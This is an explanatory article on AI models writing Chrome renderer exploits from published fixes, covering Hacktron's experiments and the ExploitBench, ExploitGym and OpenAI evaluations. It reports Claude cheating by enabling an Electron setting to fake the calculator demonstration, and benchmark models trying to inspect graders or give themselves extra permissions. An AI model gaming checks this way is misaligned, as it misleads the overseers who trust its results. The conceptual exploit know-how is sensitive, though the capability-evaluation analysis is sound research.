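# Hacktron's report that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra wrote a Chrome renderer exploit

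## How Chrome contains a hostile web page, and what an exploit must get past

In July 2026 the security company Hacktron reported that OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra had written a working renderer exploit for Google's Chrome browser. An exploit is a program or web page that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something it should not. The renderer is the Chrome process that handles a web page's content and runs its scripts, and a renderer exploit runs the attacker's code inside that process. Another barrier separates the renderer from the rest of the computer, so the significance of Hacktron's result depends on which of Chrome's barriers the exploit got past.

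### Code from strangers

Most web pages are partly programs. When someone opens an online map or a spreadsheet, the site sends code along with the text and pictures, and the browser runs it immediately, whoever wrote it, without asking the user. The code is usually in JavaScript, the web's main scripting language, or WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that need speed. A page can also load code from third parties such as advertisers. This code may run in one tab while the user's bank is open in another.

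Google builds Chrome from Chromium, an open-source project. Chromium's developers write in *Multi-process Architecture* that it is nearly impossible to build a perfectly secure rendering engine, the part of the browser that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. So they divided the browser into processes, which are separate running programs whose memory the operating system keeps apart. Kosaka's *Inside look at modern web browser (part 1)* explains that the browser process handles the address bar and privileged work such as opening files, while a renderer process handles whatever appears inside a tab. Chrome tries to give each site its own renderer, so that a hostile page does not share memory with a bank's site.

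Every renderer contains a copy of V8, Chrome's engine for running JavaScript and WebAssembly. Many other programs also use V8, including the internet company Cloudflare's system for running customers' code, and Cloudflare describes the engine's defences in *Safe in the sandbox*. V8 is fast because its compilers translate a page's code into the processor's own instructions while the page is running. *Security for Agents*, Chromium's guide for AI systems that look for flaws in the browser, requires V8 to guarantee that these instructions cannot overwrite data that JavaScript should not be able to change.

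### How a memory error gives a page new powers

Suppose a script keeps a list of ten numbers. V8 stores them side by side in memory, next to other data that includes some of V8's own records. If the script tries to access an eleventh number, V8 has to check the list's length and block the access. These checks take time, so the compilers leave one out wherever the surrounding code seems to guarantee that it could never fail. The rule a compiler uses to decide this can be wrong in rare cases. The check is then missing when it is needed, and the script can read or overwrite whatever lies beyond the end of the list.

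The memory there may hold a record of where another list begins and how long it is. An attacker who alters that record can turn a small error into a reliable way to read or change whatever memory they choose. Security researchers call a partial capability like this a primitive. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks what AI systems can do, describes exploitation as a ladder: reaching the faulty code, crashing the program, building primitives, and finally running arbitrary code. The gaps between these steps are large, and a crash gives the attacker little beyond proof that something is wrong.

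V8's developers do not expect to eliminate such errors, so they chose to contain the damage. *The V8 Sandbox* (2024) reports that every Chrome exploit caught in real attacks from 2021 to 2023 began with memory corruption in a renderer, and that 60 per cent of the flaws behind them were in V8. The usual remedy is a language such as Rust, which prevents most memory errors in the code that people write. The developers explain that this does little for V8, because a logic mistake in code free of memory errors can still lead the compiler to produce faulty instructions later, on the user's machine. Switching off the compilers would help only in part, since about half of the V8 flaws that people have found and exploited were in other components. Switching them off and also rewriting those components in a safer language could work, but the developers estimate that this would slow heavy computation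 by a factor of 1.5 to 10 or more.

### One attack, barrier by barrier

When someone follows a link to an attacker's page, the page's script can draw on that page and communicate with its own site, like any other script, and V8's checks prevent it from doing more. To get further, the attacker needs a flaw in V8 of the sort just described, which would let the script read and write the memory where V8 keeps the page's objects.

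A few years ago that was often enough to take over the renderer, because the objects in that memory contained addresses of things elsewhere in the process. An attacker who changed an address could reach anywhere in the process. The V8 sandbox, a barrier inside the renderer, closes this route by confining damage from a V8 flaw to one region of memory. Its designers replaced some of the addresses in that region with distances from the region's starting point, which can only lead to another place inside it. They replaced the others with entry numbers in a table that V8 keeps outside the region, where the script cannot alter it. A corrupted entry number can only select something already in the table. The sandbox slows typical work by about one per cent or less, so Chrome has it on by default wherever the hardware allows.

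In the V8 sandbox's technical summary, V8's developers assume that an attacker can already change anything inside the sandbox's memory region at any moment, and can perhaps read memory outside it too. The sandbox should still prevent harmful changes outside the region, so an attacker who wants to make one needs a second flaw, in the sandbox itself. When the sandbox first became eligible for Google's bug rewards in April 2024, its developers compared that release to a beta version and said they had issues left to resolve before it would be a strong boundary. They were still hopeful, because nearly all the holes found by then were simple mistakes of a kind that ordinary safety techniques can catch.

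Once past the V8 sandbox, the attacker can read and write memory throughout the renderer, and can use that access to make the process run their own instructions. This is the renderer exploit. The attacker is no longer limited to JavaScript and controls the whole process, including its connection to the browser process. Chromium's *Threat Model And Defenses Against Compromised Renderers* assumes that such a renderer will send forged messages and try to trick the more privileged parts of the browser. The browser process therefore keeps its own record of which site each renderer belongs to, and should refuse any request for another site's cookies, passwords or stored data. The document also lists gaps in this protection. On Android, for example, where memory is scarcer, only some sites get their own renderer, chiefly those where the user has typed a password before.

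The bank's data should therefore still be out of reach, and so should the computer. The process sandbox, a set of operating-system restrictions on the renderer, protects the computer. It is separate from the V8 sandbox, despite the similar name. Chromium's *Sandbox FAQ* says that a process under these restrictions can freely use only processor time and memory. It cannot write to the disk, read the user's files at will or open its own window. For anything more, it must send a request to the browser process, which can deny it. According to Chromium's design document, the purpose is to set hard limits on what code can do whatever its inputs are, since nobody can reason through every state of so large a program.

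An attacker who controls the renderer can still escape the sandbox through a flaw in a more privileged process that the renderer can send messages to, or through a flaw in the operating system, which the process sandbox does not protect against. Flaws in privileged processes can survive for a long time. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes one, found with the help of AI early that year, that had been in the code for more than 13 years. It let an attacker who controlled the renderer trick the browser into reading local files. An attacker who escapes the sandbox can run code on the computer itself, for example to copy documents or install software that stays after the browser closes.

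### Renderer exploits, full chains and the calculator

An exploit chain uses several flaws in sequence. In Chrome, a full chain runs from a web page to code outside the process sandbox. When Google tripled its rewards for full chains in 2023, it asked for a fully remote attack and a demonstration of code running outside the sandbox, according to the announcement quoted in Vumetric's *Google triples rewards for Chrome sandbox escape chain exploits* (2023). A renderer exploit is not a full chain because it still has one barrier to get past, the process sandbox.

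Google's bug bounties give some idea of how much harder a full exploit chain is than finding a single flaw. SecurityWeek's *Google Adjusts Bug Bounties* reports that in 2026 Google still paid up to $250,000 for a full chain, while the base reward for a memory-safety flaw had dropped to $500. The $500 is for the flaw alone, and the reward rises with how exploitable the flaw proves to be, so the difference between the two sums reflects more than the difficulty of getting past the last barrier.

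Hacktron uses the phrase "full chain" more loosely. In Hacktron's *I Let Claude Opus Write a Chrome Exploit*, published in April 2026, the company's chief technical officer, Mohan Pedhapati, says an attacker needs three flaws when a program's process sandbox is switched on: one in V8, one in the V8 sandbox and one to escape the process sandbox. The chat program Discord required only two, because its main window ran without a process sandbox, and he calls those two a full chain. That is fair for Discord, but against Chrome as people normally run it, the same two flaws amount to a renderer exploit.

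Pedhapati's summary of the April result ends with "It popped calc", meaning that the exploit opened the computer's calculator. Security researchers have long done this to show, without causing harm, that their code ran. The calculator suits this purpose because desktop computers generally come with one and a web page has no legitimate way to open it. An attacker could have started another program instead. Under Chromium's guide, anyone who reports a flaw should similarly provide a harmless demonstration whose effect others can verify.

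A renderer inside Chrome's process sandbox cannot start other programs. If an exploit opens the calculator, either it escaped the sandbox or the sandbox was off. Researchers sometimes turn the sandbox off to study a renderer exploit by itself, so you can't tell which happened just from a video of the calculator opening.

### Why a fix can help an attacker

A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not know about or has not yet fixed. CyberInsider reported one in V8 in June 2026, when Google released a fix and said it knew of an exploit already in use in real attacks. An n-day is a flaw that has a published fix but is still present in software that has not been updated. The "n" is the number of days since the fix came out.

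N-days take an attacker less work than zero-days. Someone hunting for a zero-day has to search an enormous body of code without knowing whether there is anything to find. With an n-day, the attacker can compare the code before and after the fix to work out what was wrong. Chromium's code is public, so anyone can do this as soon as a developer submits the fix. *The Chromium Chronicle #32* (Ressler, 2023) advises Chrome's developers not to bother disguising such changes, because attackers will see through the disguise. Google slows attackers down by withholding the accompanying bug reports, most of which stay closed for 14 weeks after the fix under the rules in Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ*.

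A fix shows which check was missing, but to run code in a renderer, an attacker still has to build the exploit primitives and get past the V8 sandbox. That work has traditionally taken an expert a good deal of time, and Hacktron gave it to an AI model.

An attacker has to work within the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users. Ressler counts the gap as ending when Google ships the fix in Chrome's main release, but it lasts longer for users. Chrome downloads updates silently but must restart to apply them, and people put off restarting because they have work open. Google's security team considers this delay a significant source of risk and is trying to make most restarts unnecessary. Chromium's *Chrome Security Update FAQ* warns companies against installing only the updates that fix flaws already under attack, since other flaws become easier and cheaper to exploit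 once their fixes are out.

Discord, Slack and Visual Studio Code are built with Electron, a toolkit for making desktop programs with web technology. Each Electron app carries its own copy of Chromium, including V8, so updating Chrome does not update the app's copy. Electron's developers explain in *Process Sandboxing* that they cannot send security updates to users and must rely on each app's maker to adopt a newer version of Electron. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a paper on apps of this kind, gives Electron's release cycle as eight weeks, against four for Chromium at the time. Electron's developers add some security fixes to older versions between releases, but they do not promise to add all of them.

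This can leave an app's copy of Chromium long out of date. When Pedhapati checked the apps on his own computer in April 2026, Discord's copy was nine major versions behind, and Slack's was even older. Electron has sandboxed renderers by default since version 20, but app makers can switch the process sandbox off, as Discord had done for its main window.

An old engine does not automatically make an app exploitable, however. A browser will open any page a stranger links to, but the best-known Electron apps, according to Electron's *Security*, mostly display their own files or content from sources they trust. An attacker would first have to get a script into the app. Hacktron acknowledges that for Discord, this would take a separate flaw in Discord's own website.

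### Some vocabulary of AI agents

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a short word or a piece of a longer one. AI companies usually charge by the token, so a token count is a rough measure of work and cost. The context window is the amount of text, in tokens, that a model can take into account at once. A task that lasts for days will exceed it. The usual solution is context compaction, which replaces the long working record with a short summary so that the model can continue, but may lose a detail that turns out to matter. The harness is the program around the model that gives it tools, runs its commands and manages its memory. Many harnesses also let a model start sub-agents, which are copies of itself that each take on part of the task. Google's team defending Chrome also built a harness, in early 2026, in which the company's Gemini model searches Chrome's code for flaws.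 The team later added a second agent, with a separate context, to act as critic. A nudge is a short prompt that gets a stalled model working again or redirects it. Nudges can come from a person or from the harness, so their number alone doesn't show how much human help the model had.

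## April 2026: Claude Opus 4.6 builds an exploit with twenty hours of human help

On 7 April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it considered so capable of attacking software that it gave access only to selected partners for defensive work. Some people dismissed the announcement as marketing, while others talked about disconnecting their servers from the internet. Eight days later Hacktron published Mohan Pedhapati's account of a test of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model that anyone could already pay to use. Pedhapati wanted to see for himself what would happen if he gave a leading model a hard, real target and asked for a working exploit.

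### The question and the target

He asked what would happen to everything that runs old code if models kept getting better at turning fixes for n-days into exploits and updates stayed slow.

Earlier tests gave some reason to expect Opus 4.6 to fail. In March Anthropic had reported that the model tried several hundred times to exploit flaws it had found in Firefox, at a total cost of about $4,000, and succeeded twice. Both exploits worked only in a test environment where researchers had removed some of the browser's defences, including its sandbox. Anthropic concluded that the model was much better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, wrote that Opus 4.6 had a near-zero success rate at developing exploits on its own.

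Pedhapati chose Chrome 138, the outdated version inside Discord's desktop app, because an attack on Discord's unsandboxed main window needed only two flaws. The target in the technical write-up is a standalone test build of Chrome 138 on an Apple computer, not the Discord app. The launch command turned off the process sandbox to match Discord's window, and the test page came from the same computer. The demonstration therefore covers only the part of an attack on Discord that begins once a hostile script is running in the window.

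Most of the other apps on Pedhapati's computer did have a process sandbox. He writes that those apps still had publicly known flaws that could be used to escape it, but he ran out of patience with guiding Opus through an exploit for one. Nobody in the experiment completed such an attack, but he was about 60 per cent confident that someone could break into Anthropic's own desktop app this way, for a few thousand dollars and with enough supervision.

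### A week, 22 sessions and $2,283

The work took about a week. Pedhapati divided it among many sessions, some run in parallel, and saved the progress between them. He also used programs that tested Claude's output and gave the model readings from a debugger, which shows what a running program is doing and what it holds in memory.

Pedhapati first listed the security flaws that Google had fixed between versions 138 and 147. He asked Claude to read the fixes in V8's public record of changes and pick an easy flaw to start from. This stage used most of the tokens. Across 22 sessions, Claude tried 27 approaches that failed, on several flaws that had looked promising. Pedhapati knew how to exploit one of these flaws, but Claude could not work it out. Neither of them could exploit another, which criminals or spies had already used in real attacks.

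After repeated wasted sessions, Pedhapati stopped letting Claude choose which flaw to pursue. He told it to concentrate on one it had already found, which he could see was workable but Claude had not identified as the easier option.

Progress was then much quicker. No public exploit existed for this flaw, but Claude used the published fix to build its first primitive in a day. The primitive could read and write memory that V8 should have kept out of reach. Google had fixed the flaw in Chrome 147, which reached users on 7 April according to VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain*. Claude therefore had the primitive no more than eight days after the release. It also worked on the Chrome that Pedhapati used every day, because he had not yet updated it. He reports only this first step on the newer browser, not the whole chain.

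To get past the V8 sandbox, Pedhapati picked a second flaw already disclosed in Chromium's bug tracker and asked Claude to combine it with the first. After four days, Claude had completed an exploit chain that could read and write memory outside the V8 sandbox, run a command and open the calculator.

The experiment used 2.33 billion tokens over 1,765 requests and cost $2,283. Opus 4.6 accounted for all but about $2 of that, so the result provides very little information about the other models Pedhapati used for small jobs. The requests averaged about 1.3 million tokens each. The model probably read most of these tokens rather than writing them, since an agent rereads its working record at every step, but Hacktron's cost table does not separate the two.

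Pedhapati also spent about 20 hours getting the model out of dead ends. He valued his effort at another $4,000, without giving a calculation, which brings the total to $6,283. He considers this cheap compared with the weeks of focused work an expert would normally need for such an exploit. He may well be right, but the saving is his estimate, since nobody did the same job without the model.

He also compared the cost with what exploits earn, and called the work already profitable. Google's v8CTF programme pays $10,000 for a valid V8 exploit, and Discord had paid his team $5,000 for an earlier submission. However, Google rewards only the first submission for the latest version. This exploit was for a much older version, so it could not have earned the $10,000, though similar work could.

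### Who did what

Claude wrote the exploit. Pedhapati says he only typed messages and never operated the debugger, explained how V8 works or taught the model exploitation techniques. He describes his part as "purely operational", though he says Claude repeatedly went off track and needed correcting.

Some of what he did fits that description. He noticed when Claude was going in circles, and he ended sessions that were making no progress. A patient person with no security background, or a program, could perhaps have done the same.

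But Pedhapati also chose both flaws, which required judgement about what was exploitable. The first choice looks especially valuable, because Claude had failed 27 times before it and had a working primitive a day later. He also writes that when the model got stuck he had to give it "very specific direction", and that he sometimes had to study part of the problem himself first. This is more than operational help, even if he never wrote any of the code.

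Few people were as well qualified as Pedhapati to give this help. His biography in *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, the July post that uses the April run as its point of comparison, credits him with finding ways to run an attacker's code in Discord and Visual Studio Code, and with research in 2022 that compromised 20 widely used Electron apps. The team behind that research had already written n-day exploits for Electron apps, including one for Discord. Pedhapati had therefore attacked the same kind of software for years, and a less experienced operator might have needed many more than 20 hours or never finished.

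Anthropic got two successes in several hundred attempts from the same model, but the human's help may not explain the whole difference, because the tests differed in other ways too. Anthropic's attempts cost between $10 and $20 each on average, while Pedhapati spent more than a hundred times as much on a single exploit. The browsers and the flaws were also different. Anthropic asked for an exploit of each particular flaw, whereas Pedhapati and Claude could abandon a flaw and look for an easier one. Together, the two results suggest that Opus 4.6 had much of the skill needed to write an exploit but could rarely finish the job alone. They aren't enough to determine how much of the gap 20 hours of expert attention closed, and how much came from the larger budget or the freedom to choose a flaw.

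### The six shortcomings

Pedhapati found managing Claude exhausting and listed six reasons why it could not yet do this work alone. In July he used the same list to judge GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra.

He began with the harness. The model needed an environment where it could run its code and see the result, a way to avoid retrying failed ideas, and coordination between parallel sessions. Setting this up was among the hardest parts of the experiment. Anthropic's researchers similarly found in their Firefox work that Claude did best when it could check its work with a separate tool that reliably showed whether it had succeeded.

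Claude also guessed where things were in memory and wrote code based on those guesses instead of checking. In exploit development, a wrong guess about a location usually causes a crash, which may give little hint of which guess was wrong. Pedhapati repeatedly told Claude to read the source code, use the debugger, understand what was happening before writing anything, and do calculations in Python instead of in text.

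The third problem was that Claude sometimes cheated by changing the task when it could not solve it. At one point it turned on an Electron setting that gives a page's scripts direct access to functions of the computer, then opened the calculator with an ordinary command. This was not an exploit, because a hostile web page cannot turn that setting on. Pedhapati caught it, but a supervisor or automatic test that checked only for the calculator would have recorded a success. The setting belongs to Electron, so this shortcut did not exist in the standalone Chrome that the write-up gives as the target.

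Long sessions caused what Pedhapati calls context collapse. Claude lost track of what it had tried and used more tokens repeating approaches that had already failed. This overlaps with his complaint about the harness, because a harness that kept a good record of failed attempts might have prevented some of the repetition. One run with one setup can't show how much of the problem came from the model and how much from the tools around it.

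The fifth item concerns gaps in Pedhapati's own knowledge. Whenever Opus got stuck on something he did not already understand, he had to learn that part of the problem from the beginning, find where the model had gone wrong, and guide it onward. This was one of the biggest drains on his time because he works more slowly than the model does. Pedhapati thought that an operator could already supervise several exploit projects at once, but each project that stalls on something the operator doesn't understand needs their full attention until they have learned it.

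Finally, once Claude got stuck, it usually did not recover by itself. It neither started afresh nor reasoned its way out, and if Pedhapati left it alone, it kept using tokens without making progress. This is probably the most important of the six for judging whether a model can work unsupervised. An agent that guesses badly or forgets things can still finish if it eventually notices and backtracks, but if it never does, it needs a person nearby throughout the job.

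All six problems are one expert's impressions of one project. Pedhapati gives examples and an overall figure of about 20 hours for his time, but he did not count how often each problem occurred or how much of that time it took. The list is a useful description of how Opus 4.6 failed, but only a rough way to measure a later model.

### How the press read it

The trade press picked up the story within days. Paganini (2026), in *AI Model Claude Opus turns bugs into exploits for just $2,283*, took it as evidence that widely available models were already dangerous, whatever Mythos Preview turned out to be able to do. He also reported that Claude had needed heavy human guidance. The $2,283 in his headline covers only the tokens. In the text he gives the cost as $6,283, but doesn't mention that $4,000 of this was the value Pedhapati put on his own effort.

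Paganini also wrote that the experiment showed models can "find and weaponize vulnerabilities". "Weaponize" is fair, but Claude worked from flaws that other people had found and Google had published. Security.NL's *Beveiligingsonderzoeker laat Claude Opus voor 2.000 dollar Chrome-exploit ontwikkelen*, a Dutch news report, stressed that the flaw was already known. It also says mistakenly that Discord paid $5,000 for this exploit, when the payment was for the earlier submission.

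VPN Central gave the most careful reading. It stressed that the target was not an up-to-date Chrome, and it described Claude as a capable but unreliable assistant that needed an expert at nearly every stage. In its view, Claude sped up the work but did not do it autonomously. The process was slow and expensive, yet a public model had taken over part of a job that used to require more human labour. Pedhapati's account supports this, although the claim that Claude sped up the work also depends on his estimate of how long it would have taken him without Claude.

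### What Pedhapati expected next

Pedhapati was more interested in the trend than in what Opus could do. In the title of his post, he asks whether the next model, perhaps Mythos, would need his help at all. He argued that later models would need less help than Opus did, citing his own week with Opus and Anthropic's chart of the Firefox test, on which Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6. He labelled this part of the post as speculation, but said that the direction was obvious even if people were exaggerating the merits of Mythos.

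Pedhapati thought it was only a matter of time before an attacker with little skill could break into unpatched software, given patience and paid access to a model. In the nearer term he expected small, expert teams to gain the most, since the outcome still depended heavily on the operator. Both predictions can hold only if the need for expert help shrinks, and one experiment with one model could not show how fast that would happen. Pedhapati had not yet been able to use Mythos Preview, and promised to report what had changed once he could. He admitted that part of him hoped the model would be a disappointment.

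## April to early July 2026: what benchmarks and OpenAI's own tests had shown

In the three months between Pedhapati's two experiments, several groups measured how well AI models write exploits, using far more flaws than he could try alone. The most relevant test is Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench, because Hacktron modelled its July task on it. OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitBench and other security tests before releasing the model to the public on 9 July.

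### Five tiers, from the faulty code to any command

Earlier tests often counted a crash as a successful exploit. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) measures how far a model gets after the crash, using 41 V8 flaws that Google had already fixed. For each flaw, the model receives V8's source code from before the fix, the fix itself, a short description and the usual tools for building and debugging V8, but no example of an attack. It has 300 turns, each made up of some thinking and one tool call, and can submit its work for grading as often as it likes.

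A grading program checks for 16 capabilities, which Lee and Brumley group into five tiers, with tier 5 the lowest.

| Tier | What the model has to demonstrate | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Its script reaches the faulty code | 2 |
| 4 | Its script triggers the flaw, for example by crashing V8 | 3 |
| 3 | It can find, forge, read and change data inside the V8 sandbox | 4 |
| 2 | It can locate, read and change data outside the V8 sandbox | 5 |
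| 1 | It can redirect the program and finally run any code it chooses | 2 |

The V8 sandbox is on throughout, so a model has to escape it to get from tier 3 to tier 2. But the target is V8 alone, running in a small test program with no process sandbox instead of in a browser. Running code there is close to a renderer exploit, though the model does not have to make the attack work inside Chrome's much larger renderer.

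In April, Pedhapati had to catch Claude using a shortcut to open the calculator. Lee and Brumley tried to make such shortcuts useless. For example, an exploit must prove that it can read memory by returning a random number that the grader has just placed there, and it must succeed in three rounds with the memory arranged differently each time. In the main set of runs, 429 submissions relied on a fixed memory location that the model had guessed or seen earlier, and none earned credit for it. Some models also tried to inspect the grading program or give themselves extra permissions, but failed.

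A model scores one point for each capability it demonstrates on a flaw, and the public leaderboard gives its average score per flaw. The best average in May was 9.90 out of 16, or about 62 per cent. A model could average 9.90 by running its own code on half of the flaws, for 16 points each, and averaging 3.8 points on the rest, so the figure doesn't mean that the best model exploited 62 per cent of the flaws. The three lowest tiers contain nine capabilities, so a model could score as much as 56 per cent without leaving the V8 sandbox.

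### The May results

The 9.90 belonged to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which used 21 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the strongest publicly available model in the test, did so with two, and no other model did so with any.

Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explain in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (2026) that the figure of 21 combines two sets of runs, each with three attempts per flaw. The harness sent the model nudges in one set but not in the other. Mythos Preview succeeded on 18 flaws without nudges, 16 with them, and 21 in at least one of the two sets. Both of GPT-5.5's successes came in a third setup, which used Codex, OpenAI's own programming harness. Lee and Brumley list only one of those successes in their paper. The leaderboard's Codex run also cost about $25 per attempt, compared with $10 in the paper, so the two counts probably come from different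 runs.

The Decoder's news report *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives average scores for Mythos Preview of 9.90 with nudges and 9.55 without, and for GPT-5.5 of 5.51 with nudges and 4.30 without. It wrongly describes the nudges as human hints. A program sent them automatically when a model had gone 50 turns without submitting anything, had used three quarters of its turns, or tried to stop early. They were instructions to submit what it had, concentrate on what it could still achieve, or carry on, and contained no advice about the flaw.

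Even these simple prompts changed the results, sometimes for the worse. With them, GPT-5.5 built primitives inside the V8 sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures. Mythos Preview made slightly more progress in the middle tiers and slightly less at the top.

An average attempt with Mythos Preview cost $204 without nudges and $299 with them. Its whole nudged run cost about $36,428, compared with $3,075 for GPT-5.5 in Codex. The Decoder concluded that OpenAI might close the gap by spending more on computing. Lee and Brumley doubt it, because the public models usually got stuck well before they ran out of turns. This is good evidence that a single agent would not have gained much from a longer run, but weaker evidence about several agents sharing the work or a person stepping in when the model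 is stuck, because ExploitBench included neither.

Opus 4.6 scored well below the leaders. Cheng and colleagues report that models older than Opus 4.6 made no progress on primitives inside the V8 sandbox, and that escaping the sandbox was the next major difficulty. The later Opus 4.7 built such primitives on 12 flaws but got outside the sandbox on only one, and only with nudges. Similarly, in April, Opus 4.6 built its first primitive in a day but relied on Pedhapati to pick the flaw to get past the V8 sandbox.

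Brumley also works at Bugcrowd, a security company that sells training tasks to AI developers. In a post on its site, he wrote that GPT-5.5 had bypassed the V8 sandbox on around half of the flaws, but his paper shows it doing so on two at most. He may have been thinking of the 22 flaws on which the model built primitives inside the sandbox.

Brumley's assessment of Mythos Preview is better supported. He thought the model was comparable to a well-trained exploitation specialist, but not to the very best people, especially those who know V8 deeply. Lee, who has reported more than 20 browser flaws, read the model's transcripts and called the model a "fairly competent" browser security researcher. In one case it carried out a plan that Lee and another expert had considered and dropped as too complicated.

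All 41 flaws were public, so a model might have read about some of them during training. The random checks prevent it from copying the memory locations in a published exploit, but it could still remember the general approach. Mythos Preview also succeeded on at least one flaw that had no public exploit. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself and gave the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results.

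### Mythos Preview against browsers

Anthropic had tested Mythos Preview on browser code before ExploitBench appeared. Carlini and colleagues repeated the Firefox experiment in which Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice, and Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Like the earlier two, these exploits worked against a test program that lacked Firefox's process sandbox, so they are closer to ExploitBench successes than to attacks on a whole browser.

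The same researchers also describe an exploit in which Mythos Preview combined four flaws in a web browser to escape both the renderer's sandbox and the operating system's. This appears to be a full chain, and a stronger result than anything in ExploitBench. Outsiders could not check it because Anthropic withheld the details, including the browser's name, while the flaws remained unfixed. Anthropic published only a digital fingerprint of its browser exploits, which would let it prove later that it had them at the time.

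Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a more independent analysis, combined about 15 security tests, most of them on writing exploits. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws, because Anthropic's partners had also started spending far more on looking for them. A task like Hacktron's starts from published fixes, so it depends more on writing exploits, where the improvement was clear.

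### Why OpenAI's scores are higher

OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), the announcement of 9 July, gives these ExploitBench scores:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 78% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40% |

Mythos 5 is the successor to Mythos Preview, released in June. Mythos Preview has 74.2 per cent here but about 62 per cent on the public leaderboard, mainly because the two scores handle repeated attempts differently. Epoch AI explains that the leaderboard averages them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the release, pools five attempts and counts a capability if the model showed it in any of them.

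Suppose a model makes five attempts at one flaw. In one it demonstrates all 16 capabilities, and in the other four it demonstrates only the nine inside the V8 sandbox. Its average score is 10.4, or 65 per cent, but its pooled score is 16, or 100 per cent. Pooling is reasonable for measuring what an attacker could achieve with several tries, since one working exploit may be enough. On the same scoring, Sol and Mythos Preview were almost level, so the gap between Sol's 73.5 per cent and the leaderboard's 62 per cent does not show that Sol had overtaken Mythos Preview. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), reported that Sol reached this level with about a third of the output tokens.

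The pooled score also implies that Sol got out of the V8 sandbox on at least 17 of the 41 flaws. Each flaw was worth 16 points, one per capability, which makes 656 in total, and 73.5 per cent of that is 482. Sol could have earned at most nine points per flaw inside the sandbox, or 369 altogether. At least 113 points must therefore have come from the seven capabilities outside it, and at seven points per flaw that takes at least 17 flaws. The score does not show how often Sol went on to run its own code, because that is only one of the 16 capabilities and a model could score almost 94 per cent without it. But Mythos Preview had nearly the same score and ran its own code on about half of the flaws, so Sol probably did so on a good number too.

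OpenAI ran these tests with reduced safeguards, so they measure what the model can do rather than what an ordinary customer could get it to do. OpenAI gave no ExploitBench score for Ultra, the setting Hacktron used, in which Sol coordinates several agents (four by default). The only security test in OpenAI's table with an Ultra score is SEC-Bench Pro, which measures how well a model can find and trigger flaws in JavaScript engines. Ultra scored 74.3 per cent, slightly above ordinary Sol's 71.2 per cent. SEC-Bench Pro does not test the harder part of exploitation, which comes after a flaw has been triggered.

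### ExploitGym

*ExploitGym* (2026), the second large test of May, gives no credit for partial progress. It covers 898 known flaws in V8, the Linux kernel and many smaller programs. The model is given an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into an exploit that runs code and retrieves a secret. A second AI model then judges whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Defences such as the V8 sandbox are off in the standard set-up, so exploiting a V8 flaw in this test is easier in that respect than reaching the top tier of ExploitBench.

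Cheng and colleagues report that, given two hours per flaw, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 flaws and Opus 4.6 on 15. OpenAI used a slightly smaller set of 869 flaws. Sol succeeded on 24.9 per cent of them in two hours and 33.7 per cent in six, while GPT-5.5's best result was 15.1 per cent. Mythos Preview's 157 successes come to about 17 per cent, but the comparison is rough because different companies ran the tests and OpenAI used a version of its service that generates text faster than the public one, which helps when there is a time limit.

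ExploitGym's developers told Epoch AI that they thought only 60 to 70 per cent of the software flaws in the benchmark's tasks could be exploited to run code. If the same is true of OpenAI's smaller set, Sol solved about half of the solvable tasks. The gain from two hours to six suggests that Sol was still making useful progress late in a run. That makes success on a task lasting days more plausible, although six hours is much shorter.

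### High, Critical and the search for unknown flaws

OpenAI classifies its models by the harm they could make possible. It rates a model High in cybersecurity if the model removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. The higher rating, Critical, applies if a model can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working exploits for them. It also applies if a model can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

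OpenAI rated Sol High but not Critical. The main evidence came from VulnLMP, an internal test in which a model looks for unknown flaws in widely used, well-defended software and tries to exploit them. ExploitBench and ExploitGym could not have settled the rating, since both use known flaws. VulnLMP's targets included browsers, and the June announcement names Chromium and Firefox. The harness lets the model follow many lines of investigation at once for days. OpenAI treats a crash only as a lead. The model must show that the flaw gives an attacker some real control, and a separate checking system must be able to confirm this.

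Sol kept investigations going for several days, reproduced and simplified crashes, explained their causes and in some cases built primitives. It was better than GPT-5.5 at recognising dead ends, and it built a primitive from a flaw that GPT-5.5 could only use to cause a crash. But it did not produce a working full chain, or anything else at the Critical level. OpenAI describes these results without giving a success rate, so it is hard to tell how close Sol came.

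OpenAI thought the model was limited mainly by its "exploit development judgement", rather than by how widely it could search. This judgement included deciding which leads deserved a lot of work, turning crashes into primitives, and ruling out flaws that could only crash a program. Pedhapati had supplied much the same judgement in April when he told Opus which flaws to work on.

### Tests by outside organisations

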